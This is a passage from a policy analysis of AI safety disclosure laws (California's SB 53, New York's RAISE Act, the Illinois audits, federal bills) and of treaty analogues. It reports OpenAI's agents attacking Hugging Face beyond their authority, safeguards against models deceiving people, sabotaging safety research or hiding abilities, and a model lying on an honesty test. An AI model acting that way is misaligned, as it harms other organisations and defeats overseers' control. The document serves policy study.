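The figures for SB 1047's audits, reporting deadline and penalties come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The committee's September analysis says the later changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lobbying had weakened the bill. This evidence of industry influence is better than the evidence for most of the EU code, although the analysis doesn't show which group asked for each change.

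Some of the changes could also be justified on other grounds. A higher revenue threshold spares smaller companies the cost of compliance. The shortage of AI auditors justified the committee's earlier decision to delay audits until 2030, but it didn't justify dropping the requirement. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor.

Less conspicuous edits also reduced what developers must tell the public. The 8 July text required a developer to publish the results of its risk assessments and describe any outside testing. The description had to cover how much access the testers had, whether they were independent and whether the developer had limited what they could tell the public or officials. The signed law requires summaries of the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer can therefore report that outsiders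 tested its model without revealing that their contract barred them from publishing their findings.

The July text would also have made developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally and may never sell. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

Other changes strengthened the bill. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a safety protocol. The signed law also requires them to comply with it and forbids false statements about their compliance. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report.

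The redaction clause hardly changed. A company may remove what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require the company to weigh secrecy against the public benefit, whereas the Seoul pledge does for commercial information. But readers can see that something is missing, which the 2023 White House commitments didn't guarantee.

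Opponents and supporters had little time to study the September text, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have updated their positions since the amendments. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate by 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

Anthropic had supported SB 53, while OpenAI had objections. The Decoder reported that OpenAI served subpoenas on groups that backed the bill, including Encode and the Midas Project, demanding their private communications about it. The groups called this intimidation. OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk and were meant to preserve evidence.

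### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. "Large" frontier developers have more than $500 million in annual revenue and face heavier duties. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets the following recipients and deadlines.

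| Disclosure | Who owes it | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time the model is released |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | Large developers | The public, in the same report | By the time the model is released |
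| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

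The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and incident response. Another is the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

The basic transparency report is short. It gives the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the developer's website and a way to contact the company. Large developers also include what they found about catastrophic risks. Any developer covered by the law can meet the duty with a system card or model card, which most leading developers already publish, so the law largely makes an existing practice mandatory. A large developer that released a flagship model with no report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be breaking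 the law.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

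Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with company names removed. It may also pass individual reports to other authorities after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

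The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, as a rule, inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Earlier versions also covered contractors, but the final law doesn't, which leaves out many outside testers who might see a problem first.

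### Binding a company to its own framework

SB 53 works mainly by requiring each company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state doesn't set the danger thresholds or choose the safeguards, but it can penalise a company that has no framework, breaks the one it has or lies about following it.

Companies had promised such frameworks in Seoul, but nobody could enforce the promise. The California legislature thought this was not enough because, according to the act's findings, the major developers had made publishing frameworks an industry practice but did not all report consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that governments should let them design the practices, then check their claims. On this view, the law is partly a way of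 gathering evidence, which legislators need because they may fix bad rules in place if they act too early but may be too late if they wait.

The provisions for checking compliance are less developed than those for disclosure. California's SB 53 does not provide for an auditor or give any agency a routine duty to test whether a company follows its framework. The Attorney General can investigate, but would usually need a complaint, a whistleblower or a visible accident to know where to look.

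### New York, Illinois and California's new rules for auditors

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the California law as mirroring the New York bill. As passed, though, the New York bill went further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

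Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53, dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states. New York still goes further in some respects. Its developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

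Similar rules in California and New York let a company that operates in both states write one framework for both. The similarity also meant that the concessions won by opponents of California's law, including the lower penalty for a first violation, largely carried over to New York.

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. California dropped a similar requirement, which in its July draft would have begun in 2030. The Illinois audits should address a basic weakness of SB 53, which is that outsiders can read a company's framework but can't see whether the company follows it. However, an auditor may find little if the framework is vague.

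California returned to auditing in September 2026 with two laws, which Mondaq summarises. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules on the qualifications and independence of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would evaluate AI models against laws and standards. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits covered by the law. From 2029 auditors must meet requirements on independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years.

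According to Mondaq, both laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one. They could still make a later audit requirement more practical, since SB 53's start date was set for 2030 because there were too few qualified auditors. They also address questions the White House accord left open, such as who counts as an auditor and what makes one independent.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

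A watchdog made the first public accusation under SB 53, against OpenAI, about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

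The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so if the group was right, OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company acknowledged that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

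Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because the company had no definitive test for it and an earlier, less advanced model had already led rankings for completing tasks alone. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI says in the safety report's introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledges on a later page that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the Midas Project, so neither side's account of the dispute is neutral.

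The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation remained publicly unresolved.

The statute's ban on false and misleading statements has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so OpenAI's interpretation would help it more against that charge than against a charge of failing to comply with its framework. The duty to comply has no such exception. A court that found the wording clear could therefore rule that OpenAI had broken the law even if the company sincerely believed otherwise.

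If the clarification changed what the framework required, rather than only explaining what it had always meant, OpenAI may have had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

Under a purely voluntary framework, OpenAI could have settled the matter by announcing its own interpretation. SB 53 lets a court decide what the words mean, but only if the Attorney General sues.

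### A hack the law didn't cover

The next test, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, was much more serious. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators instead.

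The signed law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The 8 July text also included "damage to rights in money or property", so if the attack cost Hugging Face money, OpenAI would probably have had to report it under that version. Legislators also narrowed the category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. The July text covered any such deception, while the signed law covers it only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

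Officials who receive a report of every minor fault may miss the important ones, which is a reason to keep the definition narrow, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is not a minor fault. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other organisations' security.

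California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws and not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes.

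Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public promises about safety and security, which Bonta calls deceptive. The complaint alleges that the company had assured people it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. This resembles the deception case that the FTC could bring over a broken White House accord. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. Giving up those profits could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation, depending on their size.

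OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) that it still didn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents. The court has not yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

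### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A company that faces penalties for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Gallagher's main example is Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy was detailed and voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which SB 53 did not enforce, and two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

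In an earlier case, from August 2025, xAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Anyone could spot the conflict because xAI had published a number. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" honesty, no one could have shown a conflict, and a promise that vague would give the Attorney General little to enforce under SB 53.

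Binding thresholds may distort developers' judgment as well as their wording. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Legal penalties could add to that pressure. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, much depended on OpenAI's own finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

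Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI, defends the flexible approach. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A threshold written into law in 2025 might have looked outdated within a year, and correcting it would have required another bill.

Unlike the voluntary pledges, the laws also require a company to publish its risk findings by the time it releases a model and to explain changes to its framework within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons when they changed theirs in 2025. A large developer also can't withdraw its framework, whereas Anthropic could delete the White House commitments from its website. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considers these minimum requirements low, since a company can adopt any plan it chooses as long as it doesn't violate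 the plan or lie about it.

The objection that companies can write vague frameworks is strong, but it supports adding minimum standards rather than returning to voluntary codes. A company under a voluntary code can also write a vague framework, and it faces no penalty for ignoring a precise one. The $1 million penalty is a weaker argument for the laws, because that sum is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A public finding that the company broke the law may worry its customers and investors more than the penalty would.

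Gallagher proposes a model from accounting, in which an expert body supervised by a regulator, rather than the audited companies, writes the standards. California's SB 813 could move in that direction if its verification bodies develop standards as well as check compliance. Illinois's auditors would then have firmer standards to measure companies against.

### Federal bills that could replace state rules

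Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI, though an executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws, but didn't propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification, according to Gallagher. Wiener objects that the federal government can't reasonably decline to regulate AI and also tell the states not to.

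Two more detailed proposals would create federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would have the government license outside evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model, according to Exame (2026).

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties much like those in SB 53, including published safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill would also require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to inform the department within 72 hours. Under the White House accord, by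 contrast, an auditor reports only to a committee of the company's board.

Anthropic's draft would give the government less freedom to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the access the draft gives evaluators but said it would let developers write and relax their own safety criteria, a criticism that also applies to SB 53.

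The sharper dispute is over preemption. Anthropic's draft would replace state requirements on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and would protect people in states without such laws. Depending on the final wording, it could also remove stronger state provisions, such as Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline.

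Anthropic said in June that federal law should displace state rules only if the federal regime was rigorous. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said on 18 October that the company would revise its draft's section on state laws to preserve a role for states, for example in setting standards for evaluators. It was also discussing stronger incident reporting and ways to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators. Anthropic's text is still a private draft, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other bipartisan proposal for mandatory audits and incident reports.

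## How disclosure clauses lose force in negotiation

California's legislators and the drafters of the voluntary codes worked under very different rules but weakened disclosure clauses in much the same ways. Some of this weakening can be seen by comparing published drafts, and some only in the wording of a finished code.

| How a clause loses force | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrower recipient | California's July 2025 bill would have made developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use, whereas the signed law sends summaries to a state office that keeps them confidential. |
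| A softer verb | The EU code's December 2024 draft told companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and the final version only encourages them to. |
| An exception the discloser applies itself | Under the Seoul pledge, each company decides whether the commercial harm of a disclosure is out of proportion to its benefit to society. |
| A condition such as "as necessary" | The final EU code requires companies to publish safety summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. |
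| Deferral to a later body or template | The G7 governments disagreed about monitoring in 2023 and promised to develop proposals for it later. |
| Narrative in place of measures | The OECD's pilot form asked companies to name their metrics, while the final form asks whether they use any and "with what caveats". |
| Removal of the checker | California's SB 53 lost its requirement for annual outside audits shortly before it passed. |

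These changes don't always reduce what outsiders learn. A narrower audience may get far more detail than the public would have, as the AI Office does under the final EU code. Deferral does little harm when only the format is left for later, as with the AI Act's mandatory training summary. The G7 governments, however, postponed the monitoring itself and eventually settled for a questionnaire.

Several changes together can weaken a disclosure clause more than each would alone. For example, a clause may let a company withhold commercially sensitive passages. If an auditor reads the original document, the company has to be able to defend what it withholds. If negotiators also remove the auditor, the exception has hardly any limit.

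### A bargain with no common level

Parties that all accept some disclosure can still end up with a weak clause. In a hypothetical negotiation, two governments and a firm are discussing how much the firm will publish about dangerous-capability tests on its new model, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (everything, including the test questions and the model's answers).

Government A wants outsiders to be able to check the firm's claims but doesn't want to help attackers, so it accepts 5 to 9. Government B worries more about security and its own AI industry, so it accepts 2 to 6. The firm accepts at most 4 because it thinks a fuller account would help its rivals.

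A and B could agree on level 5 or 6, and B and the firm could agree on any level from 2 to 4. But A's minimum is above the firm's maximum, so no level suits all three.

The parties could agree to disclose different amounts to different recipients. Suppose A mainly wants someone outside the firm to see the evidence. A may then accept a public level of 3, less than it first wanted, if a regulator confidentially receives 7. A public level of 3 also suits B and the firm, although the firm has to trust the regulator with the rest.

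The parties might also reach a deal through vague wording, such as a clause requiring the firm to publish "meaningful information about its test results". A reads this as a 6, with scores and methods, while the firm applies it as a 3 and publishes a few paragraphs of conclusions. B would accept either. All three can announce a success, and A may not discover the difference until the first report appears. The public gets the same 3 as in the deal with two recipients, but no regulator gets the 7.

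Or the governments could leave the firm out and agree on 5. Their text would be clear, but they couldn't use a voluntary code to get test results from a firm that hasn't joined it. Leaving the firm out makes more sense if the governments are prepared to turn the text into law, or if enough other firms sign to make the holdout look bad.

The example unrealistically assumes that disclosure fits on one scale, that everyone reports their limits honestly and that those limits stay fixed. A real clause has seven parts, so negotiators can trade an earlier deadline for less detail. A firm may claim a limit of 4 when it would accept 6. Its limit also depends on what it expects to happen if the talks fail, so a firm that expects a law requiring 7 might gladly sign a code that requires 5.

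The example also takes the parties' limits as given. A's minimum might come from a belief that the public has a right to know, and the firm's maximum from a fear of losing sales. Disagreement can weaken a clause whatever the parties' motives, so the example can't show why they disagree.

### Depth against participation

Treaty negotiators face a similar problem when they want both demanding rules and many members. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

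Downs and colleagues answered that states choose which treaties to make and usually avoid those they would keep breaking. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music. High compliance may therefore mean only that the rule was easy to follow.

The same caution applies to compliance scores for AI codes. For example, all 16 White House signatories earned full marks for reporting capabilities, but this is weak evidence that the commitment changed anything, since companies advertise capabilities anyway.

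Downs and colleagues use a model to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to cut it, and each deters cheating by threatening to raise its own tariff again for a time. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, sustaining a 5% cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation, while even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The pattern matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the numbers they chose.

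Parties to disclosure codes have even weaker threats available. A developer could respond to a rival that withholds information by publishing less itself, but that would hurt the public more than the rival. If the model applies to disclosure codes, voluntary codes without outside enforcement should contain mostly shallow promises.

Downs and colleagues cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean as one warning example. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. One alternative is to admit only states that can keep a stricter promise. Similarly, a few careful AI developers could probably agree on much more than twenty could, but the public may most need information from the developers left out. Downs and colleagues said they did not know whether states had to choose between strict commitments and wide membership.

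Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that making a treaty deeper does not always reduce participation. They studied more than 200 global environmental treaties, measuring participation by the number of ratifications. Treaties with specific obligations attracted fewer countries, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on participation. Treaties that offered members assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more countries.

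If the same is true of AI codes, drafters who give up a checker to keep companies in the code may be making an unnecessary concession. But the evidence on treaties is mixed. Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on the Bernauer study, examined the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements and found that "hard" treaties did deter ratification. Both studies cover only completed agreements, and Bernauer and colleagues accept that some of the hardest problems may never produce one.

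Companies may also react differently from states, because an AI developer might lose customers over an inspector's report, a risk that a country ratifying an environmental treaty rarely faces.

Drafters can sometimes avoid the choice between depth and membership by giving members different duties. Bernauer and colleagues cite a formal model by Gilligan in which the two conflict only if every member has to adopt the same level of policy. The EU code's separate chapters work a little like this, since xAI could accept the safety chapter and reject the other two. But readers then have less common information for comparing companies.

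### Constructive ambiguity

Negotiators sometimes choose vague wording because a clear text would make agreement impossible, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (Fischhendler, 2008) examines the water provisions of the peace agreement between Israel and Jordan. Some ambiguities let each side present the treaty differently at home, which defused opposition. Others let the two countries adjust the division of water in a future crisis without renegotiating.

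Drafters of AI codes have good reason to want flexible wording, because a clause that lists today's tests may soon be out of date. But a clause can leave the choice of test open and still require a company to name the test and publish the score. Vague wording about whether the company must publish at all mostly makes it easier for the parties to sign.

The effect of vague wording on compliance is usually hard to measure. Negotiators tend to use it for the most difficult provisions, so when states ignore a vague provision, either the wording or the difficulty could explain it. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines an unusual case that largely avoids this problem. In 1991 a handful of practitioners drafted the Paris Principles, a non-binding standard for national human rights institutions, in a couple of days. Governments adopted the text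 two years later with almost no opportunity to dilute it.

Linos and Pegram traced 22 safeguards from the Principles in 107 countries. According to their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, a country's probability of adopting a safeguard rose from 55% to 74% when the text strongly recommended it, for example by saying that institutions "shall" have a power. When the text said only that they "may" have it, the probability stayed the same or fell.

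Authoritarian governments had the worst results, either ignoring the softly worded safeguards or doing less to implement them than before. But Chile, a democracy, also used soft wording as an excuse. When it set up an institution that couldn't hear individual complaints, the responsible minister pointed out that the Principles didn't require this power.

This is partly encouraging for voluntary codes, because firm wording changed behaviour even though nobody could enforce it. But it also casts doubt on compromises such as the EU code's "encouraged to consider". Drafters may accept such wording hoping it will achieve at least something. If companies behave like the governments in the study, it may achieve nothing, or help a company defend its silence. However, companies differ from governments, and nobody has run a comparable test on AI codes.

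### Yearly reports on biology

States have almost forty years' experience with a similar disclosure regime under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons and has 189 member states. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it has no international organisation to implement it. Instead, a four-person support unit helps members, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

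In 1986 the members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about one another's biological work. The reports cover matters such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories.

The confidence-building measures under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have several of the weaknesses found in AI codes. The members originally called the measures "politically binding", and they still disagree about whether this obliges them to report or only encourages them to, according to Shearer, Potter and colleagues in *BWC confidence-building measures*. Each state decides whether the public can read its report, and nobody checks the contents. Daniel Feakes, the head of the convention's support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that the reports were never designed to assess compliance, according to an automatic transcript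 in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

For decades, most members didn't report, and Shearer and colleagues note that the share who did never passed half until 2021. A record 113 members, or about 60%, reported in 2024, and 108 had reported in 2025 by 12 September. Most reports are still not public. The public could read 31 of the 104 reports in 2023, and in August 2025 Feakes put that year's public share at 35%.

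Participation grew even though the members hadn't changed the forms since 2011, so they didn't have to dilute the questions further to attract more reports. Help with reporting may have contributed. The support unit has run 55 training activities since 2022, and the number of states that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. This fits the finding that assistance attracts members to environmental treaties. A simpler online system introduced in 2024 may also have helped, and the figures don't separate its effect from that of the assistance.

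Some states also stay silent because they can't easily collect the information. Feakes listed a lack of staff, time and technical knowledge, and said that many of the officials responsible had no legal authority to demand information from other parts of their government. A small AI company might have similar difficulties, but the largest developers can't plausibly claim to.

More reports don't necessarily create more confidence in compliance. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports have had no meaningful effect on it, partly because no central body is responsible for analysing them. At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 participants, mostly national officials who handle the reports. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 59% said they rarely or never did.

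According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), simpler reporting forms might attract more reports from members of the Biological Weapons Convention but contain less useful information, while more demanding forms might reduce the number of reports. A working group trying to strengthen the convention had until December 2026 to finish its recommendations. With four months left, it still had much to do, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

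### Differing norms and rival explanations

One explanation for weak clauses is that governments and firms disagree about who should receive what information, so a text they can all sign has to require less than some of them consider proper. If this were the main cause, drafters would mostly change who receives the information rather than remove it, and firms would be willing to give regulators what they refuse to publish.

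The EU code partly fits this account, because the public lost information while the AI Office and business customers gained some. But the model providers' joint lobbying paper also proposed giving the authorities less information. Disagreement about what the public should know doesn't explain that proposal, since the law already required the authorities to keep the documents confidential.

The G7 code fits even less well, because the reported dispute there was about monitoring rather than public reporting.

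Four other explanations make different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power | Clauses move toward whoever can do most damage by refusing | Several EU clauses moved toward companies that had threatened not to sign, but outside testers kept access that companies had called a "red line" |
| Legal limits | Duties with a clear basis in law survive better than others | The EU's mandatory training summary survived, while publication of safety summaries became conditional |
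| Haste | Gaps appear that favour nobody in particular | The White House gave companies a month to suggest rules in 2023, but the EU code's promises to the public weakened over eight months of drafting |
| Real security risk | Exceptions cover dangerous details and little else | The final EU code narrowed its exception for safety and widened the one for commercial information |

Haste is the least convincing general explanation. The Paris Principles were written very quickly and still contain many firm provisions, perhaps because governments had no time to soften them. But haste can explain particular gaps, such as the narrow definition of an incident in SB 53, which the bill's sponsor called a mistake.

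Security risk justifies some secrecy, including the classified benchmark in the 2026 White House framework, but not a broader exception for trade secrets. Legal limits explain why the EU drafters made publication conditional, but not why they dropped the balancing test for commercial information.

Bargaining power explains that change better than differing norms do, though the drafters gave no reason for it. The norms seem to explain where the information went better than they explain how much of it the public lost. This judgment is tentative because it rests on a few cases and most of the negotiating records are closed.

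The two causes are also hard to separate. A company may sincerely believe that its test results are none of the public's business, and its bargaining power lets it act on that belief.

Better evidence could help to tell the explanations apart:

- **Norms.** Researchers could ask engineers and officials with no stake in the outcome which recipients should see a particular test result, and under what conditions. If they gave the same answers as the companies, this would suggest that the companies' position reflects a wider norm as well as their own interests.
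- **Bargaining power.** Researchers could compare what the same company accepts when a code is the only option and when a law is about to pass. If it drops its objections as soon as the law looks likely, those objections probably depended on being able to refuse.
- **Legal limits.** Dated legal advice would show whether the drafters thought a clause was unlawful before companies complained about it.
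- **Haste.** If negotiators made a gap by accident, they should be willing to close it when they next revise the text.
- **Security risk.** Independent experts with security clearance could read the withheld passages and count how many would help an attacker.

Some of this evidence may already exist in minutes of the EU's closed workshops with developers or in the White House's 2023 drafts.

### Drafting remedies and their costs

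The simplest remedy is to name each recipient and say what it will get. "The AI Office will receive all test results, and the public will receive the scores" leaves much less room for argument than "relevant information will be shared as appropriate". Each additional recipient is another place secrets could leak from. A recipient also needs enough staff to use the information, as the unread biological reports show.

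A code can make publication the default, so that a company has to justify what it leaves out, as California's SB 53 already requires for redactions. Justifying omissions makes more work for lawyers, and even a short explanation may give a rival or an attacker a clue. Companies may also write less candidly when they expect to publish a document.

Deadlines help because anyone can see whether a company has met one. Rules on oil tankers show the value of requirements that are easy to check. Downs and colleagues recount that limits on oil discharges had little success between 1954 and 1978, when discharges were at least three times the legal amount. A new rule then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Compliance also depended on ports' power to turn away or detain ships without the right certificate.

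A short deadline may produce an incomplete report, so the EU code allows an interim version in some cases. A strict deadline may discourage late reports altogether. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) sets a deadline of 15 April, but the BWC Implementation Support Unit advises states in *How to submit* that a late report is "much better" than none. In 2025, only 67 states reported on time, but 108 had reported by mid-September.

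An outside judge of exceptions would probably make the biggest difference, since a company that judges its own exceptions can undo most of the other remedies. The judge could be a regulator, a court or an independent auditor, but must be able to read, protect and understand the secret material, which takes money and time. Limiting the judge to disputed omissions would reduce both. Some companies might refuse to sign, but the finding that dispute settlement attracts countries to environmental treaties suggests that drafters shouldn't assume they will.

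A clause using all four remedies might read: "Within 30 days of release, the developer will publish its dangerous-capability test results and give the regulator the full version. In the published version, the developer may remove passages that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets, but must mark each removal and give a reason. The regulator may order the developer to restore a passage."

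The firm in the hypothetical negotiation might reject this clause, because the regulator could push publication above the firm's limit of 4. The governments could offer something in return, such as an advantage in bidding for public contracts, or pass a law. If they can do neither, the study of the Paris Principles suggests that they should focus on keeping a few firm promises in the text, even if that means dropping several soft ones.

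## What voluntary codes and binding rules each get disclosed

Companies disclose some information without any code or law, because silence can make customers suspect the worst. A code or law matters for the disclosure it adds. A simple economic model of how much firms would reveal on their own helps explain where AI developers stay silent.

### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) each showed why firms may disclose information even when they could stay silent. Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own product's quality and can prove it at no cost. Customers can't observe quality, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth.

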